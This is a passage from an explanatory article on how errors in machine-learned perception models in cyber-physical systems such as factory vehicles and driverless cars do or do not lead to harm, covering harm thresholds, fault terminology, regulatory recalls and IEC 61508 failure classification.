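# Harmless and harmful errors in machine-learned control systems, and how the surrounding system masks them

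## How a model's error becomes harm, or does not

A cyber-physical system consists of computers, sensors and actuators that measure and control a physical process. Examples include cars with driver assistance, autopilots, warehouse robots and chemical plants. Many of these systems now contain a machine-learned model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to example data. The model is often used for perception, such as finding people in a camera image.

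Learned models make mistakes far more often than engineers would tolerate in a brake or a valve, and most of those mistakes hurt nobody. A *model error* is any difference between the model's output and the correct or reference output, whatever its consequences. If a car's detector loses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the car will probably behave as it would have anyway. If the detector loses the same pedestrian for six seconds, the car may hit them. Each output is equally wrong in both cases, so engineers cannot judge the danger from the model's error rate alone. The danger also depends on the rest of the machine and where it is operating.

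### The control loop

The example throughout is a hypothetical driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. All figures given for it are invented.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s |
| Reaction time, from detection to braking | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration under braking | 1 m/s² |
| Camera detector (learned) | 10 frames a second, range 15 m |
| Laser scanner (no learning) | triggers braking when anything comes within 3.5 m |

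The vehicle travels 1 m during its reaction time. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a further v²/2a, which is 2 m here, so the vehicle stops after a total of 3 m and 2.5 s.

In normal operation, the vehicle repeats the same cycle ten times a second. The camera takes an image, and the detector turns it into a list of people and their positions. Planning software uses the list to choose a command, either to drive on or to brake, and the motor and brakes carry it out. At full speed the vehicle moves 0.2 m before the camera takes its next image. Each command therefore affects what the detector receives next, which makes the system a loop.

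Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on faults in cyber-physical systems, writes the loop as three short equations. Let x be the true state of the physical process at step k, for instance where the vehicle and the person are. Then:

- the sensor measures y_k = h(x_k, v_k), where v is measurement noise;
- the controller issues a command u_k = π(x̂_k, r_k), where x̂ is the system's estimate of the state and r is its goal;
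- the process moves to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), where w is outside disturbance.

The camera detector computes the estimate x̂ from the measurement y. When it errs, x̂ differs from x. Because x̂ does not appear in the third equation, a wrong estimate can affect the physical world only through the command u. If the controller would have issued the same command on a correct estimate, the vehicle moves as it would have without the error.

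### From model error to harm

A model error hurts someone only if it produces a wrong command, the command puts the system into a hazard, and the hazard ends in harm. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For the factory vehicle, one hazard is driving at 2 m/s when nothing on board would stop it for a person ahead. *Harm* is an undesired outcome whose severity for people exceeds a stated threshold, which somebody has to choose.

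Many model errors never produce a wrong command. If the detector estimates that a person 10 m away is at 9 m, the vehicle brakes either way. If it misses someone in the next aisle, the vehicle drives on, which is still the correct command.

A wrong command does not always produce a hazard. A heavy vehicle hardly changes speed in a tenth of a second, so a brief bad command may end before it has a significant effect, and a separate safeguard may override a longer one. Both are forms of *masking*, in which the surrounding system keeps a model error from producing hazardous behaviour.

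Whether a hazard causes harm depends mostly on luck. The aisle may be empty, or the person may step aside. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building products with machine learning, makes the same distinction between hazard and harm using a pavement delivery robot. A robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians is in a hazardous condition, which is necessary but not sufficient for that kind of accident.

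A model error is *dangerous* if it can put the whole system in a hazardous state when nothing else intervenes. Such an error is still dangerous even if a safeguard catches it every time.

The usual scores for perception models do not reflect how much harm an error could cause. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that a detector loses as much recall for missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. They estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of each error that three perception systems made on two public driving datasets. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. This range gives a first idea of how many errors may be harmless, but the datasets are recordings,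 in which no vehicle could react to the errors. Kaul and colleagues offer the method for screening errors, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

### One missed frame and sixty

Suppose a person is standing 15 m ahead in the factory vehicle's path, and the planning software commands a full stop as soon as the detector reports a person in one frame. With a perfect detector, the vehicle stops after 3 m, leaving 12 m to spare. If the detector misses the person in the first frame but detects them in the second, 0.1 s later, the vehicle is 0.2 m closer when it gets the command. It then stops with 11.8 m to spare, a difference nobody in the factory would notice.

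Next, suppose the person is crouching beside a pallet and the detector misses them in every frame. The vehicle takes 6 s to go from 15 m away to 3 m away, the last point at which a detection can prevent contact. About 60 frames pass in that time, and a correct detection in any one of them would have prevented the collision. A later detection can only reduce the impact speed. If it comes at 2 m, the vehicle travels 1 m before it starts braking, and braking over the remaining metre cuts its speed to √(4 − 2), or about 1.4 m/s, at contact. If the detector never detects the person, the vehicle hits them at its full 2 m/s. Assume that the vehicle is heavily loaded and that this impact injures them.

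That is the outcome without the laser scanner. With the scanner, braking begins at 3.5 m and the vehicle stops half a metre short, so nobody is hurt even though the detector has performed just as badly.

The half metre depends on the person keeping still. Someone walking towards the vehicle at more than 0.2 m/s, a very slow shuffle, covers that distance within the 2.5 s the vehicle takes to stop. Whether the scanner fully protects people depends on the surroundings as well as on the scanner.

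Simulations support the contrast between brief and lasting errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, including 9,661 in which the software that controls the car was fed false perceptions. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86. At an error probability of 1 or 5 per cent, the odds did not differ significantly from those in the error-free runs, but at 50 per cent they were 8.5 times as high.

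Even the rare errors brought the car closer to other vehicles. In the error-free runs, its closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m. With errors at 1 per cent, the average was 1.62 m less, although collisions were not significantly more common. A count of collisions can therefore miss a loss of spare distance. All of these results come from one simulated junction, and the sizes of the effects would probably change at another.

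### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in reliable computing have their own words for this kind of chain, and the words clash with everyday machine-learning usage. A standard reference is Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They start from the service that a system delivers to its users:

- A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
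- An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. It is dormant until something activates it.

Suppose the factory detector's training images contained no crouching people. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as everyone in the factory stands upright. When someone crouches by a pallet, the image activates the fault, the network's internal values go wrong, and its output omits the person. The omission is a failure of the detector and an external fault for the planning software that receives the output. For the vehicle as a whole, it is so far only an error, because the vehicle has not yet done anything wrong.

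Engineers can rarely predict which inputs will activate such a fault. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that these inputs are hardest to identify when they fall within the system's intended conditions and resemble its training data. Some inputs that seem threatening cause no error because the model can handle them.

Many errors never become failures, which Avižienis and colleagues attribute to the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may contain redundancy, either deliberate or accidental. In its behaviour, the system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. In the factory vehicle, the laser scanner is deliberate redundancy, and after a single missed frame the next frame overwrites the mistake.

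A model error is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth, which is not quite an error in the 2004 sense. If the detector draws its box around a person two centimetres too wide, that is a model error even if it could never lead to a failure. The 2004 definition, on the other hand, covers wrong values anywhere in the machine, including the memory of a brake controller that has nothing to do with the model. The closest match in the older vocabulary is a failure of the model as a component.

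Other papers define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the three terms have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts a software-engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the 2004 order. Bulusu uses "fault" for a deviation in a signal and "error" for the resulting deviation in the estimated state. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a definition from reliability engineering, in which an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. This is very close to "model error".

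### The accuracy gap

Building a better detector is unlikely to be enough, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering. The committee notes that researchers regard a 5 per cent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test in which a model names the main object in a photograph. Established methods for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. Taken at face value, the two rates differ by a factor of 50 million, and the committee judged the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

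Some causes of error have little to do with the quality of any particular model. The National Academies committee points out that distance, darkness or fog can make an image ambiguous. Training data has gaps, and the people who label it make mistakes. Training also tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and a model can learn to rely on a coincidence in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports that committee member Thomas Dietterich said machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

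The factor of 50 million needs careful reading, however. It compares a fraction of wrongly labelled photographs with a failure rate for a whole subsystem, and the surrounding system can make those two quantities very different. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a case from aviation. A camera and a neural network look for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew if it finds one. The safety target allows it to overlook a sign in no more than 2 taxi operations out of 10,000. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them produce a detection, so it fails only when 7 or more images are misses. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

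P = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1 this comes to about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be good enough for this job. (It is also a modest job, since the pilots are the main protection and the target is far looser than 10⁻⁹.)

The result depends on the assumption that errors occur independently. By the same reasoning, if the factory vehicle's detector misses 5 per cent of frames, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.05⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸. That number is not credible, because whatever hid the crouching worker in one frame, whether the posture, the pallet or the lighting, is still there in the next, so misses come in runs.

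A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but its accuracy doesn't limit the harm from those that remain. *Safety* gives the example, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safer. The National Academies committee wants both models that maintain a verified level of accuracy across all their intended conditions and systems whose designers expect perception to be wrong some of the time.

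A surrounding system helps only to the extent that it does not fail along with the model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a planner and a safety monitor that rely on the same wrong estimate, so both accept an unsafe action. The factory vehicle's scanner avoids this problem because it has its own sensor and uses no learning, but it still depends on the same brakes as the model to stop the vehicle.

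## Deciding which outcomes count as harm

Engineers can judge which of a model's errors are tolerable only after someone has decided which outcomes are unacceptable. In the factory, a needless stop, a bruise and a broken leg are all undesirable, but they don't justify the same amount of protection. This decision should come before anyone looks at the detector's error rates, because people who already know the rates will be tempted to define harm so that their detector passes. Engineers also need to know which outcomes matter before they can choose which error rates to measure.

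### A threshold on human cost

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety for any application of machine learning as reducing both the risk of harms and the epistemic uncertainty about them. An outcome counts as a harm if its cost to people, such as the severity of an injury, exceeds the harm threshold. *Risk* is the expected cost, which engineers can calculate when they know how probable each outcome is. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge that somebody could remedy in principle, though perhaps not in practice, and it leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known.

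Suppose the factory sets its threshold for harm at an injury that makes someone miss a day's work. A collision that breaks somebody's leg would then count as harm. If the detector reports a person who is not there, the vehicle stops unnecessarily and a delivery arrives late. The late delivery is not a harm, even though enough false alarms could make the vehicle useless.

The definition does not fix where the line should go. Varshney and Alemzadeh leave that to society and to the field of application. They note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles and only tens in commercial aircraft. (These are totals, and people drive far more than they fly, so the contrast in attitudes is smaller than the numbers suggest.)

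The definition comes from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who wanted to explain what safety engineers were already doing. Their *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) lists 24 principles from the engineering literature under four headings: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain these methods. For instance, a bridge built for twice its maximum load has a reserve against errors in the engineers' theory, and the probabilities calculated from that theory do not cover such errors.

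### The same mistake at two costs

A learning algorithm adjusts a model to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible on average. The loss L(h(x), y) compares the model's output h(x), for an input x, with the correct answer y. Over m training examples the average is

R = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The situation x enters this formula only through the model's output. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the human cost may also depend on x directly, and may be high enough to count as harm in some situations but not in others. The cost is then a function of all three quantities, C(x, h(x), y). For a vehicle, x must include more than the camera image, which does not show the vehicle's speed or what it is carrying.

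Suppose the factory vehicle has no laser scanner and its detector classifies a person standing in its path as background in every frame. The loss is 1 wherever this happens. In the main aisle, the vehicle hits the person at 2 m/s and injures them, and they lose, say, 30 days' work. In the loading bay, the vehicle moves at 0.2 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the vehicle has a hundredth of the energy, and the person gets a bruise and loses perhaps a tenth of a day. If the threshold is one day of lost work, only the collision in the aisle counts as a harm. However, if the person in the loading bay has their back to a wall, the vehicle may pin them there even at 0.2 m/s, and the same mistake then counts as a harm.

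A loss that ignores the situation can rank the more harmful of two models as the better one. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with people, detector A fails in this way 100 times, always in the open part of the loading bay, and detector B fails 10 times, always in the main aisle. The average loss is 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B, so B looks ten times better. But A's failures lead to 100 × 0.1 = 10 lost working days, or 0.001 days per encounter, while B's lead to 10 × 30 = 300 days, or 0.03 per encounter. Measured by lost working days, B is thirty times worse. Kaul and colleagues' braking and swerving scores are one way to account for the situation.

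### What an average leaves out

Detector B's 0.03 days per encounter is a risk in Varshney and Alemzadeh's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of the word in risk analysis to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an influential American analysis of nuclear accidents.

The figure is a good guide only if future encounters resemble the 10,000 in the test. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why they may not. The data may come from different conditions. Even when the conditions match, the data may not include rare situations, and in those the model's output depends on unchecked assumptions in its design. The figure is also a long-run average, and a single vehicle, which meets a limited number of people, could have a serious accident early on.

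If none of the 10,000 encounters involved anyone crouching, nobody knows how often detector B would miss a crouching worker, and the 0.03 doesn't include those misses. The factory could reduce this uncertainty by testing the detector on crouching people. It could also add a safeguard, such as the laser scanner, that works however often the detector misses them.

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) defends the second approach with a thought experiment. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and a risk analysis shows that the probability of sinking is extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they would be expected to save, and the money would save more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

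Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. They would have the factory include its best guess about crouching workers in the calculation. Hansson replies that it is difficult to see how a calculation could adjust for the possibility that it is wrong. He seems right about the final decision to remove a safeguard, but a rough guess can still help the factory choose which test to run first.

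Hansson's argument has no obvious stopping point, since any calculation may be wrong and an engineer can always add one more barrier. Varshney and Alemzadeh provide one with the harm threshold, which requires designers to reduce uncertainty only where outcomes are severe enough to be harms. Below the threshold, reducing the average loss is enough. But designers must know in advance which situations fall below it, and Hansson's notion of uncertainty includes cases in which nobody knows what the possible outcomes are. For example, the designers of the factory vehicle might classify every slow collision as harmless because they never thought of the wall.

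### Estimating costs from past incidents

A factory vehicle has few ways to hurt people, but Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that most cyber-physical systems have too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone ask people how harmful each would be. They recommend estimating the harm from records of what has already gone wrong, and give robotic surgery as an example.

For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) wrote a language-processing program to search more than 2.9 million reports made from 2000 to 2013 to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States. They checked the program's results by hand and found 10,624 events involving surgical robots, of which 8,061 were device malfunctions, 1,391 were injuries and 144 were deaths. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so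 there was less than one reported event for every 150 operations. A surgeon at a console, not a learned model, controlled the robots, so the study shows how to estimate harm but not how learned models fail.

The reports show how often each kind of malfunction came with an injury or death, and how often the surgeons had to switch to a technique without the robot:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injury or death | Switched technique |
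|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 (17%) | 2% |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 120 (8%) | 2% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 (7%) | 53% |
| Unintended or failed instrument operation | 1,078 | 54 (5%) | 9% |
| System errors | 536 | 24 (4%) | 62% |

Reports of arcing, which can burn tissue, involved injuries more than three times as often as reports of instruments moving by themselves, although an engineer might well have guessed that such movement would be the most harmful. Reports of system errors involved injuries least often, probably in part because the robot's safety mechanisms raise these errors when they detect a fault. The usual consequence of a system error was a change of technique, which Alemzadeh and colleagues do not consider an adverse event in itself.

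Harm also varied with the type of surgery. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Much of that difference may arise because the operations in the first group are more complex and surgeons perform them with robots less often.

The database has serious gaps. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but they supplied only about 2 per cent of the reports. The rest came from manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report. Hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in 3 per cent of operations on average, about six times the rate in the database. If most of the missing reports concern malfunctions that hurt nobody, the percentages of injuries in the table are too high. Reports of broken instruments also jumped after the manufacturer changed its reporting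 practice in 2012. The reports also contain little information about causes. The researchers reviewed 86 deaths by hand and found that the people reporting them had attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and given little or no explanation for almost a third.

These records are therefore better for ranking the kinds of malfunction than for quantifying each one. Even so, the 2026 review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes the study as the source of the most comprehensive data on such events.

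A new kind of machine has no such history. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating rare failures, and *Safety* recommends ranking hazards by rough categories of likelihood and severity, such as "unlikely" and "severe". For the factory vehicle, these categories would be enough to rank a collision in the aisle above one in the open loading bay.

### Objections to the threshold

A threshold for single events can hide a large total. A hundred bruises that each lose a factory worker a tenth of a day add up to ten lost days, yet none of them reaches the one-day threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh assign costs to sets of events as well as to single events, so under their definition the factory could apply its threshold to a year's bruises together. It would have to fix the period in advance, because almost any nuisance would exceed the threshold if counted for long enough.

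Harms that build up slowly across society are harder to include. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude consequences that are delayed and only hypothetical, such as a lower quality of life for someone who saw an advertisement for a worse job. *Safety*, by contrast, counts stress and noise as harms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to look beyond physical harm to how AI systems reinforce systemic harms. A threshold based on injury probably captures most of what matters for a machine that carries heavy loads past people, but it would be a poor guide for software that decides who gets a loan.

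Another objection is that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. The factory's managers choose the threshold and benefit from faster deliveries, but the vehicle may hit a visiting electrician. This mismatch is greater on public roads. In January 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that one of its cars had struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The child had never agreed to share the street with the car, whether or not the car was at fault. The child had minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, which opened an investigation.

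Part of the answer is to measure harm from the position of the person who would be hurt. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that a cost function depends on whose perspective it takes. They also describe a constraint, intended for fairness between social groups, that limits one group's expected harm to 5/4 of another's. A similar limit could apply between bystanders and passengers. It would spread the risk more evenly, but bystanders still would not have consented to that risk. They may also doubt the operator's estimate of it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. These are good reasons for a public authority to have a say in which outcomes count as harm.

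Near misses raise a different problem because they cause no loss. When the laser scanner stops the vehicle half a metre from a crouching worker, the factory loses no working time, so a threshold on cost gives it no reason to act. But the definition of safety also covers uncertainty about future harms, and the near miss reduces that uncertainty by showing that people crouch beside pallets and that the detector can miss them for a whole approach. The FDA collects this kind of evidence. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that the agency's database includes malfunctions that hurt nobody but could lead to death or injury if they happened again.

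### Collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's 2025 recall in the US involved events that would fall below almost any injury threshold. NHTSA had begun investigating the company's cars in May 2024. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. NHTSA treated the minor damage as evidence that something worse could happen. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it expressed concern that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" and that some incidents happened close to pedestrians.

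NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) contains Waymo's account of 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo reported the other nine. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, so perception was not always at fault. The company was already working on better software when the investigation began, and it had updated every car by the end of 2024. In May 2025 it recalled the earlier software on 1,212 vehicles to meet its reporting obligations, without any car having to return to a workshop.

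NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing two Waymo recalls (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had reports of 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

Later recalls concerned behaviour that had caused no collisions. After one Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off, NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because they could drive on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

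Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the first, covering 3,871 vehicles, in June. It followed 13 cases in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November after 11 more incidents, again with no collisions or injuries. California had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

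Regulators sometimes close a case when the damage is slight. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) concerns a Tesla feature that lets a driver summon a car across a car park by phone. NHTSA counted 97 crashes, many of them with parking gates, parked cars and short bollards. It closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, after Tesla had released six software updates. The damage resembled that in Waymo's collisions with gates, but the Tesla feature works over short distances with a user who can stop the car, and no reported incident involved an injury or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The contrast suggests that NHTSA considers how bad an outcome could have been as well as how bad it was, although it gave no numerical threshold in its letter to Waymo or its Tesla decision. NHTSA added that closing the Tesla case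 did not mean it had found the feature free of safety defects.

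## Sorting model errors by danger and detectability

With the harm threshold set at one lost day of work, the factory's engineers can sort the detector's errors by whether each is dangerous and whether anything on board would detect it in time. Because an error's harm depends on the situation, each entry in their list has to pair an error with a situation.

### Accuracy, requirements and safety

It is natural to assume that accurate outputs are safe and inaccurate ones are not. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, replace this assumption with separate tests:

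- An output is *accurate* if it lies within certain bounds around the correct or optimal value.
- It has *failed* if it is too far from that value to meet the component's requirement.
- It is *unsafe* if it crosses a safety threshold, which engineers derive from the limits of the whole system.

They illustrate the tests with five errors, labelled ε1 to ε5. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car keeps its lane by estimating its distance to the right-hand line. Estimates within 10 cm of the true distance count as accurate, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 cm. If the car overestimates the distance, it drives closer to the line by the same amount. The lane is narrow, and the car has 8 cm to spare on the right but plenty of room on the left.

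| Error | Estimate | Accurate | Meets the requirement | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε1 | 15 cm too short | no | yes | yes |
| ε2 | 5 cm too long | yes | yes | yes |
| ε3 | 9 cm too long | yes | yes | no |
| ε4 | 15 cm too long | no | yes | no |
| ε5 | 25 cm too long | no | no | no |

In this example, ε1 and ε4 are the same size, and one is unsafe only because of its direction. Smith and colleagues also allow for wrong outputs that cause no harm, as when the factory detector misses a person in the next aisle.

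Here, ε3 and ε4 show only that the requirement was too loose for a narrow lane. A tighter requirement does not help, however, when the model accurately measures the wrong thing. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, the training data for a lane-keeping system did not include temporary or removed lane markings. On a road with removed markings, the model accurately estimates the distance to the old lines, and the car may then drive into the neighbouring lane.

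In another example, an unmanned aircraft's model learns to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work out well. The model learns to bank left because doing so often avoids a collision. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the other pilot follows the rules and the model banks left, both aircraft turn towards the same side. The model's action is optimal by the measure it was trained on, but the result may be catastrophic.

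The factory vehicle could have a similar problem. Suppose a worker is standing on a ladder beside a rack. The detector correctly places the worker's body to one side of the vehicle's path, so the planning software keeps the vehicle moving. Without the laser scanner, the vehicle would hit the foot of the ladder.

Smith and colleagues use the term *hazard contribution mode* for a way a model's output can lead to a hazard. They distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate or erroneous and whether developers could have expected it from validation. They classify the lane-marking example as expected and the aircraft example as unexpected. For expected modes, they mostly recommend prevention, such as adding the missing conditions to the training data or penalising hazardous outputs during training. Handling unexpected modes depends more on safeguards that work during operation, because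 developers do not know in advance what to prevent.

The line between expected and unexpected is blurry, because a developer who had never thought about roadworks would not have expected the old lane markings to cause trouble. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking about hazards and give only illustrative examples. The separate tests are probably more useful for sorting errors, because they lead engineers to look for danger in accurate outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

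### Safe or dangerous, detected or undetected

Engineers who build safety equipment for factories and chemical plants also sort failures by whether the equipment can detect them. Their main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a summary of university lectures on reliability, defines a failure as *dangerous* if it leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and as *safe* if it does not. A failure is *detected* if an automatic self-test finds it. The factory's laser scanner could fail in all four ways:

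| | Self-test finds it | Self-test does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The laser dies and the scanner raises an alarm | Dirt blinds the scanner, which reports an empty floor |
| Safe | A worn part would soon cause needless stops, and the scanner raises an alarm | The scanner stops the vehicle when nothing is there |

Dangerous undetected failures matter most. They stay hidden until a technician tests the equipment or somebody needs it to work.

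Two ratios summarise the grid. Let λ be a failure rate, with the subscripts S for safe, DD for dangerous detected and DU for dangerous undetected. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests find:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

The *safe failure fraction* is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give it as

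SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from an industry group, gives failure rates for a pressure transmitter. In units of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the rates are 5 for safe failures, 8 for dangerous detected failures and 5 for dangerous undetected failures. The transmitter's diagnostic coverage is therefore 8/13, or 62 per cent, and its safe failure fraction is 13/18, or 72 per cent.

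Suppose the manufacturer adds a part that often triggers needless shutdowns and does nothing else, raising the safe rate from 5 to 37. The safe failure fraction rises to 45/50, or 90 per cent, while diagnostic coverage stays at 62 per cent. The transmitter still has a dangerous undetected failure once in 2 million hours on average. If technicians test it once a year, the chance that such a failure has disabled it when the plant needs it is still about λ_DU × 8,760/2, or 0.2 per cent. The 61508 Association's formulas for this probability contain no term for safe failures.

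The inflated figure could still affect what gets built. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, explain that the standard uses architectural constraints so that designers do not choose hardware from calculated probabilities alone. The safe failure fraction helps determine how much redundancy a system needs. *The Architectural Constraint Blind Side*, by the safety consultancy exida, describes an arrangement in which two transmitters must agree before the system shuts a plant down. This arrangement needs four generic transmitters, but as few as two may be enough if their safe failure fraction is at least 90 per cent. By inflating this fraction, the added part could leave the plant with fewer transmitters and no better protection.

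The 2010 edition of the standard closed part of this loophole. It added a category of "no effect" failures so that irrelevant circuitry could not influence the fraction, according to *Safe vs Dangerous*, a guide to the definitions from the chip maker Analog Devices. Failures that cause needless shutdowns do have an effect, so they fall outside this category and still count as safe.

The percentage of a detector's errors that are harmless is a poor measure for comparing detectors. If engineers counted errors below Kaul and colleagues' critical thresholds as harmless, a detector could raise its score by drawing thousands of bounding boxes slightly too wide, without making fewer dangerous errors. A better measure is the number of dangerous errors that go undetected on board per hour of operation.

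### Why the grid fits models badly

The ratios were developed for parts that wear out or break at random. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. The PDS method, an extension from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, adds a term for systematic failures, which come from causes such as design mistakes. A model's errors are systematic, because a fixed model normally makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input.

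This undermines the idea that a component has its own failure rate. Suppose workers crouch beside pallets in the vehicle's path twice a day and the detector misses them half the time, making one persistent error a day. In a factory where nobody crouches, the same detector makes no such errors. Its error rate depends on the building and the people in it as much as on the network.

Maintenance also works differently for the detector than for the pressure transmitter. Testing the transmitter twice a year instead of once halves the average time a fault stays hidden, and the usual calculation treats the transmitter as good as new after each test. Repeating last year's tests on an unchanged detector finds nothing new, and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same network leaves every mistake in place. Engineers learn more by testing the detector on inputs nobody has tried.

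The same model error can belong in different boxes of the grid, depending on the situation. A transmitter that cannot register high pressure is dangerous wherever it is installed to prevent high pressure. A detector that misses a person for one frame may make the vehicle leave more space than it needs or cause a collision, depending on how far away the person is. The worker on the ladder does not fit in the grid, because the detector has not failed.

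The grid is still worth using if engineers apply it to pairs of errors and situations, and estimate how often each situation arises. They also need to define "detected" carefully. A self-test can find broken hardware before anyone depends on it, but a model error usually appears when the vehicle needs the output, so a check has to notice it in time to brake.

### Listing the errors

Engineers have to identify possible errors before they can sort them. The chemical industry has long used a method called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis. A team of experts divides a plant into parts and combines each property of a part with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Combining "no" with "flow", for example, prompts the team to ask what would happen if nothing came through a pipe. The team records what could go wrong, its causes and possible remedies.

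Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapt this method to machine learning. They apply it to the whole machine, to the process of developing the model, and to the layers inside the network. They also add five guide words:

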